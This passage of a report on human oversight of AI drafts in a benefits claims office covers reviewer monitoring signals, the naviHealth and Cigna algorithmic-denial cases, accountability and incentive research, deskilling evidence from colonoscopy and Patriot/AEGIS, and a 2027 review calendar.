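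Organisations also need to check the records. GAO found that some US airports went years without sending their projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. This limited how far the TSA could use the results to improve training. The TSA has since fixed the problem. GAO also reported that the TSA had found the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable. A claims office that relies on one analyst and a spreadsheet could make the same mistakes more easily.

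### Signals from reviewers' behaviour

Testing reviewers with planted errors takes weeks of data. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose faster signals for people who oversee AI agents. An organisation could watch whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or whether reviewers fail to spend longer on more complex work. It could also track whether reviewers disagree less as the day goes on, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing.

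These are proposals, which Mitchell and colleagues have not tested, and each signal has innocent explanations:

| Signal | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | What the claims office can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | The reviewer skims | The reviewer has learned where to look | Catch rate before and after the change |
| Long files take no longer than short ones | The reviewer reads only the draft | The extra pages are duplicates | Planted errors deep in long files |
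| Fewer rejections late in the day | Fatigue | Easier claims arrive in the afternoon | The same comparison with letters in random order |
| Fewer requests for documents | The reviewer has stopped asking | Applicants now send complete files | Whether approved files had gaps |

Time is the easiest of these measures to record but also the easiest to misread, because a reviewer can look at the right page for long enough without taking it in. In one of Chen and Howe's experiments, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target with planted targets in use, compared with 13.5 seconds without them, but their sensitivity was not convincingly better. In the circuit-board experiment described earlier, people working after a robot spent about as long as people working alone but found fewer defects.

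Mitchell and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. If Osei learns that short reviews look bad, she can leave a file open while she does something else, which makes the office's figure look better but slows its service.

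The surveillance objection is stronger for these signals than for planted errors, which test the work itself at a few known moments. Timing every page records a person's activity all day and reveals much less about whether they catch mistakes. The claims office could reasonably have the analyst look only at weekly team figures, delete the underlying logs after a month, and let reviewers see their own. If the team's review times stop rising with the length of the file, the analyst can plant more errors in long files for the next few weeks to check whether reviewers are missing mistakes.

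Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors will miss about one a week, so the response to a single miss should be minor, such as a break. Retraining makes sense when several reviewers miss the same kind of planted error, but the office should first check whether they could reasonably have found it from the file.

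## Setting targets and appraisals that reward scrutiny

A reviewer who misses a planted error may get a break or some retraining, but her appraisal affects her pay and perhaps her job. If the appraisal rewards agreeing with the AI, she has a good reason to agree, even if she has the time and authority to challenge it. One American company had a written target that rewarded agreement.

### A target for agreeing with an algorithm

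naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, managed rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and predicts how many days of nursing-home care the patient will need.

STAT (2023), a health news site, reported that staff were already objecting in 2021, as their superiors kept refusing requests for longer stays than the software predicted. Several of the patients were so ill that they needed daily infusions for infections. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and in 2023 it narrowed this to 1%. Staff who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Amber Lynch, a case manager whom naviHealth dismissed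 in 2023, told STAT that she was "just a moneymaker for this company" and not an advocate.

*Denied by AI*, STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards, describes the 1% as an overall target, which suggests that it applied to many patients as a group. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with an average prediction of 17 days, or 850 days in all. A 1% margin gives her eight and a half extra days across all of them. If one patient gets an infection and needs ten more days, that exceeds the margin, and she can meet the target only by sending someone else home early. The Association of Health Care Journalists, in *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), notes that the target made no allowance for differences in patients' health, and that when staff argued for more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

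UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. UnitedHealth also told Healthcare Dive that it doesn't use nH Predict for coverage decisions, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. That could be formally correct, since a physician can sign every refusal. But staff should be able to depart from a guide when they have a reason, and the target penalised them for doing so.

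The target also made the evidence of the predictions' accuracy unreliable. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* reproduces the start of STAT's first story, about Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer, another company, stopped paying on day 17. If payment stops on the predicted day, most patients will leave at about that time, and the prediction will look accurate when compared with the length of the stay.

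Appeals could have given staff better feedback, but very few patients appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces the widely quoted "90% error rate" to a lawsuit claiming that about 90% of appeals against these refusals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure can't be the error rate for all refusals, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Across all insurers, more than 80% of appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals succeeded in 2023, so the figure is also less unusual than it sounds.

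A successful appeal could also come very late. *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* (KFF Health News) describes Ken Drost, an 87-year-old whose insurer wanted to stop paying after the 16 days naviHealth had predicted. He still needed help getting out of bed, so he paid $2,624 for another week. He lost two appeals, and the insurer agreed to pay just before the hearing for his third.

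A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the staff's account, but it can't show how many refusals were wrong, and the pandemic disrupted nursing-home care in the same years.

### Where the Lokken case stands

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023.

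In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The remaining claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for the staff who make recommendations on such care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). Those records should show how the target affected people's jobs. So far the public knows about this mainly from leaked documents and former employees.

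The plaintiffs also argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they paid for clinicians' reviews and got an algorithm instead (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September 2026 the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the plaintiffs must ask by 31 December 2026 to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Georgetown Law lists a later scheduling order from 18 September, so those dates may have changed. The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of its physicians.

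### Targets for speed

An organisation can get much the same result without mentioning the algorithm if it asks for more decisions than people can make carefully. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large US insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, whereas spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000 hours. A system called PxDx flagged claims where the test didn't match the diagnosis on Cigna's list, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches.

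Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and covers common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. Patients could still be billed for that treatment, however. A short review doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, because a program can compare two codes perfectly well. But if the program did all the checking, the doctor's signature only made it look like a medical review. Members have sued Cigna in California, and a *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives the company until 23 December 2026 to oppose their request to proceed as a class.

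The 2023 report describes bulk approval but not a target that caused it. In 2024 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published a closer parallel. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said she kept finding mistakes in the refusals that nurses drafted for her to sign, and took time to correct them. Cigna ranked its medical directors by output on a monthly dashboard, and she said managers threatened to fire her for being slow. Cigna replied that it doesn't allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews. Doctors who are told to be thorough but ranked each month on output will probably pay more attention to the ranking.

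### Answering for accuracy

The right targets might encourage checking. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this by making students in a simulated flying task accountable for different things. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors, of omission and commission alike. Students who had to answer for other parts of the task did not improve. Accountability for performance or accuracy thus worked better than ordering people to verify, which Skitka's group also tried. The results suggest that a reviewer held accountable for clearing her queue will focus on that rather than on checking the output.

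Two other experiments complicate this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for military targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable for their results. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also feel accountable already, in which case another reminder adds little.

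What people think their audience wants also matters. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. The person they answer to should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy, and people should be unable to guess that person's views. When they can guess, they tend to give the answer that will please. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, likewise warn that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. Everyone in the claims office knows that the benefits manager wants a shorter queue, so someone else should ask Osei how she decided.

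Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished accountability for the process (how someone reached a decision) from accountability for the outcome (whether it turned out well). They found that process accountability generally led to more even-handed thinking, while outcome accountability could make people defend earlier mistakes.

A later study involving Tetlock qualifies this. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Those held accountable for their outcomes made more accurate forecasts than those held accountable for their process. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew, and combining the two kept much of both benefits. But forecasters make many predictions and find out whether each came true, while Osei rarely learns which of her approvals were wrong, and whether one of them ends in an eviction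 is largely luck.

The claims office can therefore ask about her process in individual cases and use outcomes only across many cases. Once a month, someone from internal audit picks five of her letters at random and asks how she decided them, before either of them knows whether she was right. This takes about half an hour, the time it takes to check three letters.

### Paying for accuracy

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,784 online workers, those offered a bonus for accuracy were no more accurate than the others. Each worker saw ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, with a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from each, and had to say whether the figure was right. Half of the workers could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

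The bonus averaged 7.5p a person, or about 4% of basic pay, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small or too hard to win. The errors people missed also suggest that a bonus can't make workers notice breaches of rules they don't understand. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count.

Larger or more direct rewards have done a little better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking factual claims could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate by getting at least 80% right. Their overall accuracy didn't rise. They seemed to do better on harder items, but that result only just reached statistical significance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could earn money on each question sought the AI's advice less often, relied on it less and gave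 more correct answers.

These results are compatible if a reward works when it depends on each answer and extra effort can improve that answer. In a claims office, extra effort could improve reviewers' answers, but the office couldn't tie a reward to each one because it doesn't know the right answer to most real letters. It could pay reviewers for catching planted errors, but they would then have a financial reason to learn what the tests look like.

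Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although only 1,230 participants answered the questions about attitudes. Some employers are now encouraging AI use instead. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Meta would assess staff on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026. That may suit software developers, but a reviewer could read it as an instruction to approve more drafts.

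### Why an override quota backfires

A manager who worries about rubber-stamping may be tempted to demand a minimum number of overrides. Suppose the office sets the minimum at 5%, the careful reviewer's rate in the previous section, and the supplier then improves the AI until only 25 letters in 1,000 are wrong. She would now reject 30 letters, ten of them wrongly, so she has to find 20 more. Only five of the 970 letters she approved are wrong, so almost anything she adds will be a correct letter. The table also shows a cap on overrides, with a reviewer who chooses blindly among the letters she wanted to reject:

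| Rule, per 1,000 letters | Letters rejected | Errors corrected | Correct letters rejected | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| At least 5% | 50 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| At most 1.5% | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Even if her 20 extra rejections included all five remaining errors, the net gain would be zero, which is still worse than having no quota.

Wanting to look independent can do similar damage, even when no money depends on how people look. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants had reason to worry about how relying on an AI would make them look. They followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Participants knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The drop implies that the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter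 of the time.

Most reviewers under a quota would probably try to meet it without harming applicants, by changing a few words in a correct letter if the software counts that as an override. The office would meet its quota every month but learn nothing from these overrides.

### What a check is worth

Speed targets are easier to resist if the office can say what a check is worth. A check pays when

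error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

Suppose an average wrong letter does £2,000 of harm to the applicant and the office combined, and a ten-minute check costs £15 in staff time, overheads and delay. If 5% of letters are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £80. The check would still be worth more than it costs if only 1% of letters were wrong, or if the reviewer caught only one error in six. Among the riskiest 80 letters, where nine are wrong, a check is worth £180.

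The other 220 letters contain six errors, so checking each one is worth about £44, which is also well above £15. On these figures the office has too few reviewers, and a manager could show the calculation to whoever sets the budget.

As in the earlier net-gain formula, the harm from false alarms has to be subtracted. If 5% of letters are wrong, the false alarm rate is 5% and each false alarm does £200 of harm, the £80 gain falls by £9.50. If each false alarm did £2,000 of harm instead, the gain would fall by £95, and the check would do more harm than good.

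If a manager halves the time per check, the office saves £7.50 a letter, but if the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, it also lets through an extra £20 of harm per letter. The saving appears in the manager's budget, while most of the harm falls on applicants. The case against shorter checks is less clear if reviewers use the saved five minutes to check a letter that would otherwise go out unread. Halving the check on one of the riskiest letters lets through £45 more harm, while a five-minute check on one of the others prevents about £33. The full check is still better for the riskiest letters, though not by much, and a modest change in the catch rates would make the shorter checks better.

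The £2,000 is the weakest figure, because it averages many small underpayments with a few evictions. An office that can't agree on it can instead calculate the break-even loss, £375 here, and ask whether a typical wrong letter does more harm than that.

### A scorecard for the claims office

The office can now decide what to count and for whom:

| Measure | Belongs to | Effect on pay | How people could game it |
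|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Team, each quarter; individual results for coaching only | Never | Learn to recognise the tests |
| False alarm rate | Team, next to the catch rate; individual cases for discussion | Never | Approve anything doubtful |
| Quality of written reasons | Individual | May count in the yearly appraisal, as met or not met | Copy a form of words |
| Concerns raised | Team | Never | Split one fault into several concerns |
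| Override rate | The analyst, as a prompt to look further | Never | Make trivial edits |
| Letters checked and time per letter | Team, for planning | Never | Skim, or leave files open |
| Protected hours delivered, and time taken to settle concerns | Benefits manager | Yes | Book the hours and then interrupt them |
| Errors in letters that go out | Benefits manager, judged over a year | Yes | Influence which letters the audit examines |

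Catch rates stay out of pay mainly because they depend too much on luck. Based on the airport figures, even a full year of about 220 planted errors would give a reliability of only 0.73 to 0.85, which is around the minimum for scores with consequences. The AI will also have changed during that year. A reviewer whose results stay low should get help, and perhaps a different area of work.

Written reasons suit individual appraisal better because the reviewer controls them. Osei already records which document settled the case for the five letters a day she decides before seeing the draft. Each quarter, an auditor or a reviewer from another team takes ten of these records and opens the files. A reason earns one point if it names a document that bears on the decision, another if the document supports her conclusion, and a third if she says what would have changed her mind. The marker shouldn't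 know whether the letter later proved wrong. Marking all three reviewers' reasons takes about five hours a quarter, and a second marker should repeat a few to see whether the scores agree. A low score is a reason to talk to her. The office handles the approval of unread files separately, under its rules on recklessness.

The number of concerns staff raise should not count towards their targets or appraisal scores. Rewarding each concern would bring in more, most of them trivial, and a target for fewer would lead staff to stop raising them. The office can thank Farrow publicly for finding the misread certificates without adding to her score.

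If an organisation combines the measures into one score, a better catch rate could hide a rise in false alarms. Someone has to judge openly whether that trade is worth making, but the score's weights would fix the answer without open discussion.

### The targets above the reviewer

A speed target in the benefits manager's own appraisal can undermine all of this. Suppose her bosses expect her to decide 95% of claims within ten working days. When Whitlock is away, Osei and Farrow have ten hours between them for checking. If the manager still wants 90 letters checked, each check gets six minutes and 40 seconds. The office is short of a reviewer on 90 days a year, so checks could regularly be this rushed even though she hasn't told anyone to be less careful and the reviewers' own scorecard hasn't changed.

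Dropping the time target would be a mistake, because applicants need their money and a slow office can also cause people to lose their homes. Speed targets sometimes do a great deal of good. Hospitals in England had to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours. Many patients left just before the deadline, a sign that staff were timing their decisions to meet it, but the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target reduced deaths among the affected patients by about 14%.

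The office can keep the target but change how it works. The daily target should be six checked letters for each reviewer hour available, so that it falls to 60 when someone is away. The office should count letters on hold for a suspected fault separately, because otherwise every concern Farrow raises makes her manager look worse. The manager should get no credit for speed unless the office also meets its accuracy standard. If speed and accuracy had equal weight, the manager could make up for wrong letters by sending letters faster.

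The accuracy standard should be measured over a long period. The random sample covers about 200 otherwise unread letters a month and would turn up about four errors, but the number could range from one to nine by chance alone. Over a year, the sample would turn up about 52 errors, give or take 14. The head of internal audit should choose the sample and report the result, because the reviewers who check the letters work for the manager whose appraisal depends on that result.

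The executive who approved the system may also have a target, usually the saving promised when the office bought it. If that saving assumed three minutes a letter, the ten-minute check will look like an overspend every month. The office should recalculate the saving with the full cost of checking included before anyone's appraisal depends on it.

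## Keeping reviewers alert and skilled over the years

Suppose that by January 2027 the claims office has its named reviewers, tests and scorecard in place. The office is more likely to weaken them through small decisions that each make sense at the time than to abolish them.

Farrow retires, and her successor has never decided a claim without an AI draft. The colleague who covered for absent reviewers moves to another department, and there is no money to replace her. In a busy week the benefits manager lets a few risky letters go out unchecked. Nobody complains, so she does it again the next month, and by autumn it is normal practice. The supplier has changed the AI twice, but the register still lists the known errors of an old version.

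Suppose reviewers start checking 90% of each day's 80 riskiest letters instead of all of them, and catching 70% of the errors in the letters they check instead of 80%. They then catch about 5.7 of the nine errors in that group each day instead of 7.2, so about 30 more wrong letters go out each month, although the written procedure hasn't changed.

### Bainbridge's irony and the colonoscopy study

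In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. People used to learn on routine cases, but the machine now handles those and leaves people the rare and difficult ones. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have. Osei decided housing claims for years before the AI arrived, but Farrow's successor has only ever checked drafts.

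Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

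The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that other differences between the patients probably remain, and that nobody recorded how long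 the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming the AI alone, as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A Norwegian trial gives some reassurance. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

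| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once doctors had used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (same measure) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But the figures for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure would also not detect it if doctors became worse at finding very small growths.

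The Polish rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rates with and without the tool could both be lower because patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become less careful in general. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection held up over three years, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result as reassuring. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. The literature review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence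 of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study, and the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" in a later exchange of letters.

Deskilling among people who review AI output is therefore plausible but not established. A claims office should still plan for it, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, will keep using the AI.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Skill also depends on what an organisation trains people to do and expects of them. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army and Navy, whose air-defence systems, Patriot and AEGIS, have very similar abilities. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, label them friendly or hostile, and guide missiles towards targets. Both can also be set to fire without waiting for a person, though a person can still halt the engagement.

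| | Patriot (US Army) | AEGIS (US Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic firing mode as the default in 2002 guidance | Preference for decisions by people |
| Staffing | Operators who mostly accepted the system's identification | Several qualified sailors who identify each target |
| Training | Rote drills more than judgement | Warnings that the equipment can fail, and that the crew is responsible |
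| Failure | Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003, with three deaths | An airliner shot down in 1988, with 290 deaths |

The Army adopted its doctrine because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the crews' trust in it. On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In some of these incidents, the system was waiting for a person's approval, and an operator confirmed a target that the system had misidentified.

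*Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, reports that Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe was already known from exercises. Pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. A Pentagon advisory board wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the problem. Crews and commanders had apparently come to accept it.

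The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a worse disaster. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an AEGIS ship, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. AEGIS correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing everyone on board.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people can misread a system under stress even when they have been trained to be sceptical of it. However, one of the training manuals they quote to show the Navy's scepticism dates from 1991, three years after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. This weakens their comparison, because the Navy may have become more sceptical after the shootdown, or because of it.

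*Machine Failing* blames the design more than the crews. The AEGIS display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued in the 1970s for adding that figure. After the 2003 incidents, the Army began a project on the vigilance of Patriot operators. The project ended by warning against blaming the operators too much and pointed to design decisions made years earlier.

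Design and training could both have contributed. The claims office should therefore check the screen layout and the workload before concluding that a reviewer has become careless. If the late documents are behind a second tab, telling Osei to be more sceptical of the AI will not help her find them.

### Regular work without the AI

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that losing some practice is not always harmful, because a doctor who relies on the AI to spot growths can give more attention to other parts of the examination. The loss becomes dangerous when an organisation fails to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance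 with and without it.

They cite no trial of AI-off practice, and the Polish figures give some reason to doubt that it preserves skill. After the tool was introduced, the doctors did 47% of the examinations in the study without it. If their skill did decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice may also need feedback, so that people learn what they missed.

Osei already gets some unaided practice because she decides five letters a day before seeing the draft. But this doesn't cover the whole job, which includes asking for missing documents and explaining a decision to the applicant. The office could give each reviewer one claim a week to handle from start to finish without the AI, and have a colleague mark the result. If that takes 45 minutes instead of ten, each reviewer would do three or four fewer of the week's 150 checks.

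New reviewers need more practice. Farrow's successor could spend her first two weeks deciding claims by hand, preferably before Farrow leaves. That would take 50 hours of reviewing time, enough for 300 checks, but she would decide about 65 claims in that time.

An auditor already opens the files behind ten of each reviewer's first answers every quarter, and can audit unaided work separately with little extra work by recording whether each answer was right. Thirty answers a quarter are enough to detect only a large change, but 120 a year are enough to estimate the team's unaided accuracy to within about six percentage points. If that figure falls while the final letters stay accurate, the reviewers are becoming dependent on the AI.

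### Limits on continuous checking

Fatigue sets in over minutes and hours. European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of studying X-ray images at a time, after which they must take a ten-minute break or do a different job. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, where people watching a screen for rare, simple signals often got worse after 15 to 20 minutes.

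Buser and her colleagues tested the 20-minute limit on professional screeners. In a laboratory, 71 screeners worked for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group became worse at detecting threats, although those without breaks reported more distress. A four-month study at a European airport then compared 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour with 19 who kept to 20 minutes. Detection declined with time only when screeners were checking many images a minute, and those allowed to work longer did not report more distress.

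Buser concludes that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Screeners in the long-session group could stop early when they felt tired, so the field results are better evidence for a flexible limit than for a compulsory hour.

Nobody in these studies was reading claims files, and one letter every ten minutes is a far slower pace than theirs. The findings suggest that the office should worry more about how many letters people check per hour than how long each session lasts. It could limit sessions to 90 minutes, let people stop sooner, and give them other work as a break. A normal working day has room for these breaks and the five hours of checking, so the number of checks need not fall.

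The office can also test its own limit. It plants about 700 errors a year, so the analyst can compare catch rates in the first and second halves of sessions. The analyst could probably detect a drop of about nine percentage points.

### Keeping the work worth doing

Even rested and skilled reviewers can stop seeing the point of their work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Even with that light load, the tutors found the work repetitive and boring, and mentioned it less and less in their weekly meetings.

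The tutors' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Their doubt was reasonable, because the project used their feedback to change the assistant only once. In week nine the researchers added features to the software. Tutors liked being able to filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other, but they still weren't sure whether their work mattered. Some also noticed that they were giving contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply one, because somebody has to decide what the AI should do.

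The study covered only eight tutors and didn't measure the errors they caught, so it can't show that bored reviewers miss more. It does suggest two inexpensive steps. Once a month, the analyst can send the reviewers a page listing what changed because of their corrections. The benefits manager can also write down how to settle recurring doubtful points, such as when two tenants count as a couple. The office needs those rulings anyway, since a catch rate means little if reviewers and auditors disagree about what an error is.

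The office shouldn't copy the filter, because reviewers who pick their own letters would tend to skip the dull ones, which may be just as likely to contain errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation between tasks, although they have not tested it. Osei and Farrow already swap for a day each fortnight. A permanent exchange of areas would bring a fresh view to each area and prepare the office for a resignation, but it would also interrupt the experience that lets one person recognise a repeated fault. If two reviewers exchange areas and each manages 25 letters a day instead of 30 for the first month, the office loses 200 checks. An exchange every two years is probably often enough, and it should never come just after a change of model.

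### Refreshers and new versions of the AI

Refresher exercises can easily become rote drills. *Machine Failing* describes tests of AEGIS in which threats came from a predictable direction and aircraft left the area just before each test, so the crews could guess what was coming and when.

The claims office should use its own real failures, such as the misread medical certificates, and mix them with correct letters. Some sessions should contain no errors at all. The analyst should also borrow cases from other offices, so that reviewers meet unfamiliar failures. A two-hour session each quarter means the team does 36 fewer checks. No one knows how long the benefit lasts, which is one reason to repeat the sessions.

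A new version of the AI can make much of this experience outdated. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to requalify users when a system changes. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce new versions at least two weeks ahead. Before a new version goes live, the analyst runs it on 300 closed claims. If 30 of the new drafts differ from the settled decisions, examining them takes about five hours. For the next month, the planted errors should come from the mistakes the new version made.

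The supplier also needs to know how the office uses the system. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's tracking became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they doubted crews would run the system that long without restarting it.

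### A calendar for 2027

| When | What the office does | Cost | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | Each reviewer handles one claim without the AI | 10 or 11 checks | Anyone skips two weeks in a row |
| Every month | The analyst reports catch and false alarm rates, and tells reviewers what their corrections changed | Two hours of the analyst's time | The team catches fewer than 40 of 60 planted errors |
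| January, April, July, October | Refresher exercise | 36 checks | Two reviewers miss the same error |
| March, June, September, December | Review of catch rates, unaided answers and protected hours | Half a day for the analyst and manager | The catch rate has fallen for two quarters |
| 1 June | Renewal of the reviewer register and a decision on rotation | 200 checks if two people exchange areas | An area has no trained deputy |
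| September | New estimate of what a check is worth, before managers set the budget | Half a day | The proposed hours won't cover the riskiest letters |
| November | Outside audit | Three days of an auditor's time | The auditor's catch rate is well below the office's own |
| Each new version of the AI | Test on closed claims, then new planted errors | About five hours, plus preparation | A new kind of error, or more errors than before |

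The weekly claims, the refreshers and one exchange of areas take the place of about 870 checks, or 4% of the 22,500 that three reviewers could make in a year. Reviewers still catch more errors overall with the programme if their catch rate would otherwise fall from 80% to below about 77%.

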